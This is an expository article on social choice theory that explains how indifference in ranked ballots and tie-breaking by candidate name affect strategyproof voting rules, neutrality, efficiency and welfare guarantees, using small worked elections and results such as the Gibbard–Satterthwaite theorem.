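# Ties in ranked ballots: how indifference and tie-breaking by candidate name affect truthful voting and its welfare guarantees

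## Rankings, ties and truthful voting rules

A voting rule takes a group's ballots and produces an outcome. On a ranked ballot, each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. Researchers in social choice theory, the branch of economics and computer science that studies voting rules, have examined for half a century whether a voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. A rule is truthful (often called strategyproof) if no voter can ever gain this way, whatever the others report. The best-known theorems about truthful rules assume that no voter ranks two candidates equal. Many voters would do so if allowed, and some of the theorems fail when they do.

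### One election and two kinds of tie

Three voters have to choose among three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*, voter 2 ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, and voter 3 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*.

All three ballots are strict rankings, which order every candidate with no ties. A weak ranking allows ties. If voter 1 liked *a* best and thought the other two equally bad, the ballot would read *a*, {*b*, *c*}, with braces around the candidates that share a place. A strict ranking is a weak ranking without ties.

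A tie in a ballot, which expresses one voter's indifference, can occur without a tie in the outcome, and vice versa. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the three strict ballots above give each candidate one first place, so the outcome is a three-way tie although no voter is indifferent. If voters 2 and 3 both put *b* first, *b* wins outright, even if voter 1 has ties below first place. Both kinds of tie can be broken by a name order, which is an order of the candidates fixed before the vote, here alphabetical. It elects *a* from the three-way tie, and it turns the ballot *a*, {*b*, *c*} into the strict ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, called the ballot's completion.

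Indifference also differs from a missing comparison. In a weak ranking, for any two candidates, the voter finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, the voter is indifferent. If neither holds, the comparison is missing. If voter 1 ranks *a* first and leaves the rest blank, voter 1 may find *b* and *c* equally bad or may never have heard of either. Treating every missing comparison as a tie does not always work. Suppose a voter prefers *a* to *c* and knows nothing about *b*. Then *a* would tie with *b* and *b* would tie with *c*, so *a* would have to tie with *c*, which contradicts the voter's preference for *a* over *c*.

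Real elections blur the distinction between indifference and lack of information. Under instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, most jurisdictions accept partly blank ballots and drop a ballot from the count once all the candidates ranked on it are eliminated. In *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, Delemazure and Peters (2024) propose letting voters give several candidates the same rank, and recommend this both for voters who are truly indifferent and for those who know too little to choose. A counting rule can treat both kinds of voter alike, but a theory of incentives has to distinguish them, because an indifferent voter loses nothing however the tie is broken, while an uninformed one may lose a good deal without knowing it. The theorems are about indifference, so they apply to a blank only if the voter is indifferent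 among the unranked candidates.

### What a rule uses and whom it favours

An ordinal rule uses only the rankings, while a cardinal rule may also use numbers that express how strongly voters feel. Suppose the three voters value the candidates as follows, with each voter giving 0 to their worst candidate and 1 to their best.

| Voter | Ranking | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
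| 1 | *a*, *c*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Range voting, the standard cardinal rule, elects the candidate with the highest total, which is *b* here. Plurality is ordinal, so its result would be the same if voter 3 valued *b* at 0.2.

A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that the outcome doesn't change when voters exchange ballots. It is neutral if it treats all candidates alike, so that renaming the candidates only renames the result. In this election, no ordinal rule that picks a single winner without using chance can be both. Renaming *a* as *c*, *c* as *b*, and *b* as *a* produces the same three ballots, held by different voters. An anonymous rule must then pick the same winner, but a neutral rule must pick a different one, because every candidate has been renamed. Brandt, Saile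 and Stricker (2018) make the same point in *Voting with Ties* using two voters who disagree about two candidates. Plurality with ties broken by name order is not neutral. Other rules keep both properties by returning a set of winners or a lottery.

Candidate *x* Pareto-dominates candidate *y* if every voter finds *x* at least as good as *y* and at least one finds *x* better. No candidate dominates another in the election above. If voter 1 instead liked *a* and *b* equally and *c* least, *b* would dominate *a*, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer *b* to *a*. When all rankings are strict, *x* dominates *y* exactly when every voter ranks *x* higher.

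A dictator is a voter whose top choice wins regardless of the other ballots. If the dictator has several top choices, the winner is always one of them.

### Truthfulness with a single winner

A rule that elects one candidate without using chance is truthful if no voter can ever get a winner they truly prefer by casting a false ballot instead of an honest one, whatever their true ranking and the other voters' ballots. Switching the winner between two candidates whom the voter ranks equally does not count as a gain.

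Plurality with a name order fails this test. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use an example that fits the election here. If everyone votes honestly, the three-way tie is broken alphabetically and *a*, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 puts *b* first instead, *b* wins with two votes, which voter 3 prefers. Range voting also fails, in a way peculiar to cardinal rules, because a voter can change the result by changing scores without reordering the candidates. Voter 1 slightly prefers *c* to *b* and can make *c* win by raising its score from 0.1 to 0.95, which brings its total to 1.95, just above that of *b*.

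Any ordinal rule that avoids this difficulty has a serious drawback. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For strict rankings, the theorem is that a truthful rule that elects a single winner without chance must be dictatorial if at least three candidates can each win under some set of ballots. Under a dictatorial rule, one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite among the candidates who can win.

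The theorem needs the condition of at least three candidates because majority vote between two is truthful, since a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. The theorem implies that for each non-dictatorial rule of this kind, there is some set of ballots at which a voter would gain by lying. It does not imply that some voter would gain by lying in every election under, say, plurality.

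### Truthfulness when chance plays a part

A rule that uses chance outputs a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. A voter's ranking alone does not determine which of two lotteries the voter prefers. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh, voter 3 ranks the candidates *c*, *b*, *a* and might face a choice between *b* for certain and a fair coin toss between *c* and *a*. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5, so a voter who values *b* at 0.9 should take *b*, and one who values *b* at 0.2 should take the coin toss.

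In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) defines an ordinal rule as truthful if, for every valuation that fits a voter's ranking, the honest ballot gives that voter at least as high an expected value as any other ballot, whatever the other voters do.

A second definition of truthfulness does not use valuations. An upper part of a ranking is a candidate together with every candidate the voter likes at least as much. For voter 3, the upper parts are {*c*}, {*b*, *c*} and the set of all candidates. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every upper part, it gives at least as high a chance of electing a candidate from that part. A rule is truthful in this sense if the lottery from an honest ballot always stochastically dominates any lottery the voter could get by lying.

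For ordinal rules the two definitions pick out the same rules, and a little algebra shows why. Voter 3's expected value from any lottery equals

value of *a* + (value of *b* − value of *a*) × chance that *b* or *c* wins + (value of *c* − value of *b*) × chance that *c* wins.

Both differences in brackets are positive for voter 3. So if honesty gives the best chance for each upper part, it also gives the best expected value, whatever the exact numbers. Conversely, suppose some lie raised the chance that *c* wins. If *b* is worth barely more than *a*, expected value depends almost entirely on the chance of *c*, so the lie increases the voter's expected value. Gibbard's proof relies on such valuations. The converse requires an ordinal rule, because only then does the voter face the same pair of lotteries under every valuation that fits the ranking. A cardinal rule can change the lottery as the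 reported numbers change, so theorists use expected value for cardinal rules, computed with the voter's actual valuation.

Two rules illustrate the test. Random dictatorship draws a voter uniformly at random and elects that voter's favourite, so here each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If voter 3 falsely puts *b* first, the chance of *c* falls from 1/3 to 0 and the chance of {*b*, *c*} stays at 2/3, so voter 3 gains nothing on either count. Under plurality with outcome ties broken by lot, honesty again gives each candidate 1/3, but the same lie makes *b* certain to win. The chance of *c* falls to 0 while the chance of {*b*, *c*} rises to 1, so neither lottery dominates the other. If voter 3 values *b* at 0.9, the lie raises their expected value from about 0.63 to 0.9, so the rule is not truthful.

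Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, study a more lenient standard, which counts a lie as a manipulation only if it benefits the voter under every valuation consistent with the voter's true ranking. Voter 3's lie would not count, since it would leave the voter worse off when *b* is worth 0.2. Gibbard's stricter standard is the most common in the literature, and "truthful" without qualification refers to it.

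The second definition covers ties without any change of wording, as in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015). An upper part never separates candidates whom the voter ranks equally. If voter 3 ranked *b* and *c* equally, {*c*} would no longer be an upper part. This would remove the comparison on which the lie did badly, so *b* for certain would beat the even three-way lottery under every valuation. Each tie leaves fewer comparisons, so a voter with ties can rank more pairs of lotteries.

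### The welfare ratio

Truthfulness concerns voters' incentives and does not guarantee good outcomes. One way to measure how good the outcomes are is to add up the values in the table. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, divide a rule's expected total value by the best candidate's total and take the worst case over all possible valuations of all the voters. The result is the rule's welfare ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that the rule always elects a candidate with the highest total.

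The scale from 0 to 1 is part of the definition. A voter's choices among lotteries determine the valuation only up to the choice of zero point and unit, so adding valuations across voters would be meaningless without some convention. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that this convention is arguably ad hoc, but defend it on the grounds that range voting adds up scores in the same way. Even when ties are allowed, the convention excludes voters who are indifferent among all the candidates, because they have no worst and best candidates to value at 0 and 1.

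In the table, random dictatorship has an expected total of (1.1 + 1.9 + 1.1)/3, or about 1.37. The best candidate, *b*, has 1.9, so the share is about 0.72. As the two values of 0.1 shrink towards 0 and the 0.9 rises towards 1, the totals approach 1, 2 and 1, and the share approaches 2/3. The share never reaches 2/3 with strict rankings, because at exactly 0 voter 1 would rank *b* and *c* equally. The welfare ratio is therefore a limit that the worst cases approach, and for random dictatorship with three voters and three candidates it is at most 2/3.

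Most of that calculation also applies to rules other than random dictatorship. By the renaming argument, every ordinal, anonymous and neutral rule must give each candidate a probability of 1/3 here. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use an election with the same structure to show that no truthful ordinal rule can have a welfare guarantee above 2/3 for elections of this size.

### Why theorists exclude ties, and why voters have them

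Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen say they ban ties "primarily for convenience", to avoid awkward qualifications in their definitions and in the older results they cite. Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, calls the ban unnecessary and defines the same ratio with ties allowed.

The ban on ties describes voters poorly. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) give the example of a voter who cares strongly about the environment and finds every party that denies climate change equally unacceptable. They also note that it is laborious to put, for example, 20 candidates in strict order. Delemazure and Peters report that in Australia's 1983 Senate election, voters in New South Wales had to rank 62 candidates strictly, and 11.1% of the ballots were invalid. The figure fell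 to 3.5% after a reform let voters rank fewer candidates or rank parties instead.

In some problems, ties arise from the structure of the choices. Suppose three flatmates vote on how to allot three rooms. The candidates are the six possible allotments, and each flatmate gets any given room in two of them. A flatmate who cares only about their own room is therefore indifferent within three pairs of candidates, even if they have firm views about the rooms.

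Counts of actual ties are harder to interpret. Delemazure and Peters found that 899 of the 206,117 ballots in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election (0.4%) could be read as weak rankings with at least one tie. American instant-runoff elections treat a shared rank as an error, so the figure covers only people who tied candidates anyway, some of them surely by mistake. It is a poor guide to how many voters would tie candidates if the ballot offered that option.

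There is a better reason than convenience to ban ties when proving that no truthful rule can achieve some goal. A rule that is truthful for all weak rankings, which allow ties, is still truthful when every voter has a strict ranking. So a proof that no truthful rule achieves the goal on strict rankings also applies to rules that accept ties. But a truthful rule designed for strict rankings doesn't specify how to handle a tied ballot, and it must be extended to such ballots without giving voters a reason to lie. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen therefore wanted their rules to work with ties and their upper bounds to hold without them. They achieved this for every theorem except one upper bound, which they could prove only by letting voters be indifferent.

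## What breaking ties by candidate name preserves and what it loses

The simplest way to extend a rule for strict rankings to ballots with ties is to break the ties by name order and then apply the rule. If the original rule is ordinal and truthful, the extended rule is truthful too. However, it favours candidates who come early in the name order, and it can elect a Pareto-dominated candidate even if the original rule never does.

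### Completing ballots and breaking a tied result

The same ballots can produce different winners depending on whether the name order is used to break ties within each ballot before the count or only among tied winners afterwards. Suppose three voters choose between *a* and *b* by majority. Voter 1 prefers *b*, and voters 2 and 3 are indifferent. Breaking ties within ballots by name puts *a* above *b* for voters 2 and 3, so *a* wins by two votes to one. If the rule leaves indifferent voters out and uses the name order only to settle an equal count, *b* wins by one vote to none.

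### Why completion keeps a rule truthful

Any ordinal rule that is truthful for strict rankings, whether or not it uses chance, can be extended to ballots with ties. The extended rule breaks the ties in each ballot by candidate name, then applies the original rule to the completed ballots.

The proof that no voter can gain by lying uses the upper parts of a ranking, the sets that contain a candidate and everyone the voter likes at least as much. Every upper part of a weak ranking is also an upper part of its completion. For example, the ranking {*b*, *c*}, *a* has the upper parts {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Its completion, *b*, *c*, *a*, has both of these and also {*b*}. This holds in general because a voter strictly prefers everyone inside an upper part to everyone outside it, and completion changes the order only among tied candidates.

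Now suppose a voter whose true ranking is {*b*, *c*}, *a* considers a false ballot.

1. The extended rule completes the false ballot too, so the lie amounts to submitting some strict ranking to the original rule.
2. The other voters' completed ballots stay the same.
3. The original rule is truthful for a voter whose true ranking is *b*, *c*, *a*. For each upper part of that ranking, honesty therefore gives at least as high a chance as the lie of electing someone from it.
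4. Those upper parts include every upper part of {*b*, *c*}, *a*. The honest lottery therefore stochastically dominates the one from the lie, as truthfulness requires.

Under a rule without chance, if a lie replaced the winner with someone the voter strictly prefers, the new winner would also rank higher in the voter's completed ballot. The same lie would therefore have worked against the original rule.

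Lee uses completion by name in two families of rules. Rules in the first family draw a voter at random and then elect one of that voter's *q* favourite candidates, again at random. Rules in the second draw two candidates, hold a vote between them, and toss a coin if neither reaches a fixed quota above half. Lee lists both families as truthful without a proof, but this follows from the argument above because both are truthful on strict rankings.

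The argument holds under Gibbard's standard of truthfulness but fails under the more lenient standard of Brandt and Lederer, where a lie counts as a manipulation only if it helps under every valuation that fits the voter's ranking. Their omninomination rule, which draws the winner uniformly from all candidates with at least one first place, meets the lenient standard on strict rankings. Suppose voter 1's ranking is {*a*, *b*}, *c*, while voter 2 puts *a* first and voter 3 puts *c* first. After completion, voter 1's ballot is *a*, *b*, *c*, so *a* and *c* each win with probability 1/2. If voter 1 reports *b*, *a*, *c* instead, each candidate wins with probability 1/3. The chance that one of voter 1's two favourites wins rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a gain under every valuation that fits voter 1's ranking. For a voter who truly ranked the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, the same lie would not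 count as a manipulation, because it lowers the chance of *a*. That was the only comparison against the lie, and it does not apply to voter 1, whose tie removes {*a*} from the upper parts.

### When one ballot affects another voter's ties

Step 2 can fail if a voter's ballot influences how the rule breaks other voters' ties. Suppose a majority rule counts each indifferent voter as a supporter of whichever candidate has fewer declared supporters. In the three-voter election, voter 1 prefers *b*. If voter 1 votes honestly, the rule counts voters 2 and 3 for *a*, who wins. If voter 1 falsely reports a preference for *a*, the rule counts voters 2 and 3 for *b*, so voter 1's preferred candidate wins by two votes to one.

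A rule can let a voter's ballot affect how that voter's own ties are broken and still be truthful. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) gives an example with two voters and three candidates, of whom only *a* and *b* can win. If voter 1 prefers one of these two, that candidate wins. If voter 1 is indifferent between them and ranks *c* above them, *b* wins. If voter 1 is indifferent and ranks *c* below them, *b* wins only if voter 2 prefers *b* to *a*. Voter 1 can therefore change the winner by moving a candidate who can never win. The rule is still truthful because voter 1 has this power only when indifferent between the possible winners.

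A voter's influence over other voters' ties is also harmless if it always works in that voter's favour. Suppose the rule breaks everyone's ties by copying voter 1's ranking, and uses the name order only where voter 1 is indifferent too. Gibbard proved, as Brandt and Lederer recall, that under a truthful rule for strict rankings, moving a candidate up one place can only shift probability to that candidate from the one it overtakes. If voter 1 is honest, the other voters' ties follow voter 1's true order. A lie can only reverse some of those pairs, which shifts probability towards candidates voter 1 likes no better. Voter 1 therefore still has no reason to lie, and the rule stays truthful, but it gives voter 1 a special role.

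### The costs: neutrality, efficiency and coalitions

If the original rule is anonymous and every ballot uses the same name order, the extended rule is anonymous too, because a completed ballot does not depend on who cast it. If each voter had a personal name order, the rule would still be truthful, but two voters could change the result by exchanging ballots.

Breaking ties by candidate name does not preserve neutrality. If all three voters are indifferent between *a* and *b*, swapping the two names leaves every ballot unchanged. A neutral rule would have to swap the winner too, but completion elects *a* both times. Lee observes that the two families of rules described above are neutral on strict rankings but not on ballots with ties.

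Completion can also make a rule lose Pareto efficiency, the property of never electing a dominated candidate. In the original three-voter election, *b* dominates *a* because voter 1 prefers *b* and the others are indifferent, yet *a* wins after completion. The same can happen in larger electorates. If 50 of 101 voters prefer *b* and the other 51 are indifferent, completion ranks *a* first on those 51 ballots, and *a* wins. Completion does preserve a weaker guarantee. If every voter strictly prefers *b* to *a*, every completed ballot ranks *b* above *a*, so a rule that is efficient on strict rankings will not elect *a*.

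With two candidates, this loss is easy to avoid. A majority vote among the voters who have a preference, with equal counts decided by name order, is truthful, anonymous and efficient. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, point out that when voters may be indifferent, a truthful rule need not be efficient even if each candidate can win. They also argue that efficiency is not always desirable. For example, if *a* is a club's present constitution and *b* a proposed replacement, the members may not want the change to pass when only one member favours it and everyone else is indifferent.

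The three-voter election also shows how indifference can let a coalition manipulate the vote. If voter 2 reports a preference for *b*, *b* wins by two votes to one. Voter 1 gains and voter 2 loses nothing, although neither could have gained by lying alone. This could not happen under majority vote with strict preferences, because anyone willing to help *b* would already be voting for *b*.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a coalition must achieve. If every member has to gain, truthfulness for individuals also rules out manipulation by coalitions when there are finitely many voters, as Basile and colleagues note. To prove this for two possible winners, suppose a group whose members all prefer *b* could replace *a* with *b* by lying together. If they switch to their false ballots one at a time, one of the switches must change the winner from *a* to *b*. The voter who makes that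 switch prefers *b* and so would gain by lying alone against the other ballots as they then stand, which truthfulness rules out. The proof fails if the group may include indifferent voters, because one of them may make that switch and gain nothing from it.

Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, considers the stronger requirement that no group can, by misreporting, make one member better off without making another worse off. With more than two voters, only constant rules and what Manjunath calls "consensus" rules satisfy it. One consensus rule elects *b* if somebody prefers *b* and nobody prefers *a*, and otherwise elects *a*. It is efficient, but it lets a single supporter of *a* block *b*. Majority vote among the voters with a preference fails the requirement. If one voter prefers *a*, one prefers *b* and the third is indifferent, the name order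 elects *a*, but the third voter can make *b* win by claiming to prefer it, and be no worse off.

### Drawing the order at random

If the original rule is neutral, drawing the name order uniformly at random makes the extended rule neutral too, so a candidate's chance of winning doesn't depend on its name. The rule also stays truthful as long as the draw doesn't depend on the ballots, because an honest ballot gives every upper part of the voter's ranking at least as high a chance of containing the winner as any other ballot would, under each possible order and therefore on average. Once the order is known, the candidate at the front still has the advantage.

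Choosing the order of names at random does not restore efficiency. In the three-voter election, the dominated candidate *a* comes first in half of the orders, so it wins with probability 1/2. Drawing a separate order for each ballot reduces this to 1/4, because *a* then wins only if it comes first in both indifferent voters' orders.

To remain efficient, the rule has to break ties according to the voters' preferences. One method is to break them by voter 1's ranking, then any that remain by voter 2's, and so on, with the name order as a last resort. If *b* dominates *a*, the first voter in this sequence who is not indifferent between them prefers *b*. Every completed ballot then ranks *b* above *a*, so a rule that is efficient on strict rankings stays efficient. The rule also stays truthful, for the same reason as when it copies a single voter. The sequence favours voters who come earlier,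 but drawing it at random makes the voters' chances equal again.

### Breaking a tied outcome does not make a rule truthful

Completion preserves truthfulness that a rule already has, but applying a name order to the outcome cannot make a manipulable rule truthful. Suppose five voters use plurality, of whom two put *a* first, two put *b* first, and the fifth has the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*. If everyone is honest, *a* and *b* tie with two votes each and the name order elects *a*, the fifth voter's last choice. If the fifth voter puts *b* first instead, *b* wins with three votes. If the name order placed *b* before *a*, a fifth voter with the ranking *c*, *a*, *b* would have the same incentive to misreport.

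Breaking the tie at random does not remove the incentive to lie either. If a coin toss settles the tie, the fifth voter's lie raises *b*'s chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, and *c* has no chance either way, so the lie benefits the voter under every valuation that fits the ranking. If the rule instead draws one of the five ballots at random and follows its preference between *a* and *b*, an honest vote gives *b* a 3/5 chance, while the lie still makes *b* certain to win.

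Settling the tie by a head-to-head vote elects *b*, whom three of the five voters prefer to *a*. This removes the fifth voter's motive to vote dishonestly but creates one in other elections. Suppose that three of seven voters put *a* first, two put *b* first and two have the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*. Honest voting elects *a* outright. If one of the last two voters puts *b* first instead, *a* and *b* tie with three votes each, and *b* wins the head-to-head vote by four to three. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under any deterministic tie-break for plurality with three or more candidates, some voter can gain by voting dishonestly in some election.

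*General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2015) argues that tie-breaking matters even if ties are rare in large elections. A strategic voter cares only about the situations in which one vote changes the result, so the way the rule handles those situations determines how the voter behaves.

Breaking ties by candidate name also does not make a successful lie hard to find. In *Ties Matter*, Obraztsova and colleagues (2011) observe that a known algorithm for finding such lies still works when a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties. They show that some other tie-breaking rules make the problem computationally hard, although a lie that is hard to find can still benefit a voter.

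When voters can hold only certain rankings, the choice of tie-break can decide whether a rule is truthful. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* studies the rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. For some restricted sets of rankings, this rule is truthful with a suitable tie-break. For a set the paper calls rich, the rule is truthful with every tie-break only if the set consists of one ranking and its rotations, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cab*.

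### Why one winner may be too few for fairness

All deterministic tie-breaks share a limitation unrelated to incentives. When two voters disagree about two candidates, the renaming argument given earlier shows that no rule with a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) uses this case to introduce the general problem.

Hervé Moulin found exactly when the conflict arises for strict rankings. As Xia states the result, an anonymous and neutral rule that always elects a single winner exists if and only if the number of candidates cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, where each divisor is greater than 1 and may be used more than once.

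| Voters | Candidates | Suitable sum | Anonymous, neutral, single winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Impossible |
| 6 | 5 | 2 + 3 | Impossible |
| 3 | 2 | None | Possible |
| 2 | 3 | None | Possible |

The case of six voters and five candidates shows where the divisors come from. Consider a renaming that swaps *a* and *b* and rotates *c*, *d* and *e*. Applied repeatedly to the ballot *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, it cycles through six different ballots. If each voter casts a different one of these, the renaming moves every candidate but leaves the collection of ballots unchanged. An anonymous rule must then elect the same candidate as before the renaming, while a neutral rule must elect a different one.

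Even where Moulin's condition permits a rule, that rule may have to elect a candidate whom every voter ranks last. If two voters submit the rankings *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c*, exchanging *a* and *b* leaves the pair of ballots unchanged, so an anonymous and neutral rule must elect *c*. A single-winner rule can be anonymous, neutral and also efficient only if no whole number from 2 up to the number of candidates divides the number of voters. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) calls this a very strong condition that rules out such tie-breaks in most cases.

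When ballots can contain ties, no rule can be anonymous, neutral and decisive, even in the cases where strict rankings allow one. If every voter ranks all the candidates equally, every renaming of the candidates leaves the ballots unchanged, so a neutral rule cannot choose a single winner. With three voters and two candidates, for example, majority vote has all three properties on strict rankings, but it has no neutral way to choose when all three voters are indifferent. Little may be at stake when no voter cares who wins, but if only one voter is indifferent and the other two disagree, the choice matters to both of them, and the conflict is the same as in the two-voter election.

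Incomplete ballots can have a similar effect. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, close to a million people voted, and each could rank up to five of 13 candidates. Xia proves that with this kind of ballot and this many candidates, no anonymous and neutral rule can always elect a single winner once there are at least 85 voters.

### Other ways to choose among tied winners

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) separates what the ballots can settle from what any tie-break must decide arbitrarily. Two tied candidates are indistinguishable if some renaming of the candidates turns one into the other and leaves the ballots and standings unchanged. In the five-voter plurality election, *a* and *b* have equal scores, but the fifth ballot distinguishes them, so a neutral tie-break can choose between them. Feys proves that when two tied candidates are indistinguishable,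 any tie-break that ranks all candidates strictly must treat some of them unequally.

Xia constructs a tie-break that is anonymous and neutral in every election where any tie-break could be. It picks a renaming of the candidates that puts the tally of ballots earliest in a fixed order, then chooses a winner in the renamed election and translates the name back. Elections that differ only in the names of voters and candidates therefore get matching winners, except where symmetry makes this impossible. For strict rankings, a computer can find the winner efficiently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies, so the method cannot make an anonymous rule truthful when there are three or more possible winners.

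Breaking ties by copying one voter's ranking, as when a committee's chair has the casting vote, avoids favouring a candidate by name but gives up anonymity. The loss can be partial, since a casting vote still treats the other members equally. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, look for conditions under which tie-breaks can satisfy weaker forms of anonymity and neutrality.

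Freeman and colleagues require both properties in full, so they break ties randomly. Choosing uniformly among the tied candidates satisfies both properties, and so does drawing one of the cast ballots at random and electing its highest-ranked tied candidate. The two methods can give candidates different chances of winning. Suppose the ballots are *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *a* > *c*, *c* > *a* > *b* and *c* > *b* > *a*, and all three candidates tie. A uniform draw gives each candidate a 1/3 chance, while a random ballot gives *c* a 1/2 chance and *a* and *b* 1/4 each.

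Some rules can run into ties before the final result. Freeman and colleagues give an example for instant runoff voting in which three voters rank the candidates *c*, *b*, *a*, two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Candidates *a* and *b* tie for elimination. If *a* is eliminated, *b* beats *c* by four votes to three, and if *b* is eliminated, *a* beats *c* by the same margin. Eliminating both would elect *c*, who loses if a name order or a coin flip settles the tie. One solution is to declare a tie among all candidates who could win under some way of breaking the earlier ties, here *a* and *b*. For instant runoff voting, however, finding all such candidates is computationally hard in general.

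As an alternative, Freeman and colleagues propose giving each ballot a tiny random change in weight and counting again. With normally distributed changes, this is the only anonymous and neutral scheme of its kind that satisfies four technical conditions, one of which is that copying the whole electorate any number of times leaves the chances unchanged. It is easy to compute whenever the underlying rule is. They leave its effect on strategic voting for later research, but part of the effect under plurality is visible in the five-voter election. Small changes in weight leave *a* with some chance of winning if the fifth voter is honest, whereas a false vote for *b* makes *b* certain to win.

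## Single-winner rules without chance when voters may be indifferent

When rankings are strict and three or more candidates can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every truthful rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's ballot alone determines the winner. When voters may be indifferent, the winner is still one of the dictator's favourites among the candidates who can win. But if there are several favourites, the theorem does not determine who chooses among them, and truthful rules differ widely in this respect. With only two possible winners, a truthful rule needs no dictator, and allowing ties greatly increases the number of such rules.

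### What remains of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The result for weak rankings follows from the one for strict rankings. The proof uses the fact that, under a truthful rule, if *x* wins and a voter switches to a strict ranking with *x* first, *x* still wins. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking was the new one could make *x* win by submitting the old ballot.

1. Suppose *x* wins under some set of ballots. If the voters switch one at a time to strict rankings with *x* first, *x* keeps winning. Every possible winner can therefore also win when all ballots are strict. The original theorem then applies, and one voter, say voter 1, is a dictator on strict ballots.
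2. Now suppose that, on ballots with ties, *y* wins although voter 1 prefers another possible winner, *x*. If all the other voters switch to strict rankings with *y* first, *y* still wins.
3. If voter 1 then submits a strict ranking with *x* first, every ballot is strict and the dictator's choice, *x*, wins. Voter 1 has gained by lying, which contradicts truthfulness.

If voter 1 likes *x* and *y* equally, the switch in step 3 brings no gain, so there is no contradiction and either candidate may win.

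### Serial dictatorship

One way to choose among a dictator's favourites is to consult the other voters in a fixed order. Serial dictatorship does this as follows.

1. The field starts with all the candidates.
2. Voter 1's favourites stay in the field and the rest drop out.
3. Of the candidates still in the field, only voter 2's favourites stay, then only voter 3's, and so on.
4. If several candidates are left after the last voter, every voter is indifferent among them, and the name order picks one.

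Drawing the order of voters at random gives random serial dictatorship, which Brandl and colleagues call perhaps the best-known extension of random dictatorship to weak rankings.

The rule is truthful because no voter can gain by lying. The ballots of earlier voters determine the field that each voter faces, and the voter cannot change it. An honest ballot guarantees that one of the voter's favourites in that field wins. If the voter lies, the winner still comes from the same field, so the voter cannot like the result any better.

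The rule is also efficient, for the same reason that breaking ties by one voter's ranking after another is efficient. If *b* dominates *a*, the first voter who is not indifferent between them removes *a*, unless *a* is already out.

A dictatorship that breaks ties by name is also truthful, but it can elect a dominated candidate. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates {*a*, *b*}, *c*, voter 2 ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, and voter 3 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Breaking the tie by name elects *a*, although voter 1 likes *b* just as much and both other voters prefer *b* to *a*. Under serial dictatorship, voter 1 narrows the choice to *a* and *b*, and voter 2 then chooses *b*. The two rules elect the same candidate whenever voter 1 has a single favourite.

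Efficiency doesn't protect the remaining voters very well, though. Suppose that among 100 voters, voter 1 ranks *a* and *b* tied for first, voter 2 prefers *a* to *b*, and the other 98 prefer *b* to *a*. Serial dictatorship elects *a*, which is efficient because switching to *b* would hurt voter 2.

### Settling a dictator's tie by majority

In that election, the other 99 voters could instead settle the tie by majority vote, and *b* would win by 98 votes to one. This rule is also truthful. Voter 1 gets a favourite either way and has no reason to lie. The others cannot affect which two candidates voter 1 leaves tied, so they face a majority vote between those two, where lying never helps them.

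The method no longer guarantees truthful voting if voter 1 leaves three candidates. If three other voters then choose by plurality with a name order, one of them may gain by lying, as in the three-voter election described earlier. Other voting methods that treat the three voters alike also give a voter a reason to lie in some election, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to their choice among the three remaining candidates.

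*Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain* (Larsson and Svensson, 2006) characterises truthful voting rules on weak rankings as combining sequential dictatorship with voting by extended committees. In sequential dictatorship, voters narrow the field one after another. Extended committees are a family of rules for two candidates that includes majority vote.

The two parts fit together because the theorem can apply more than once. If a rule is truthful and efficient and voter 1's ballot is held fixed, the other voters face a truthful rule for choosing among voter 1's favourites. Each of those favourites can win, because efficiency requires electing the one that all the other voters like best. If there are at least three favourites, the theorem requires a second dictator, who narrows the field again. If there are exactly two, a committee can decide instead. This argument needs efficiency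 because a dictatorship that breaks ties by name is truthful but uses only the dictator's ballot.

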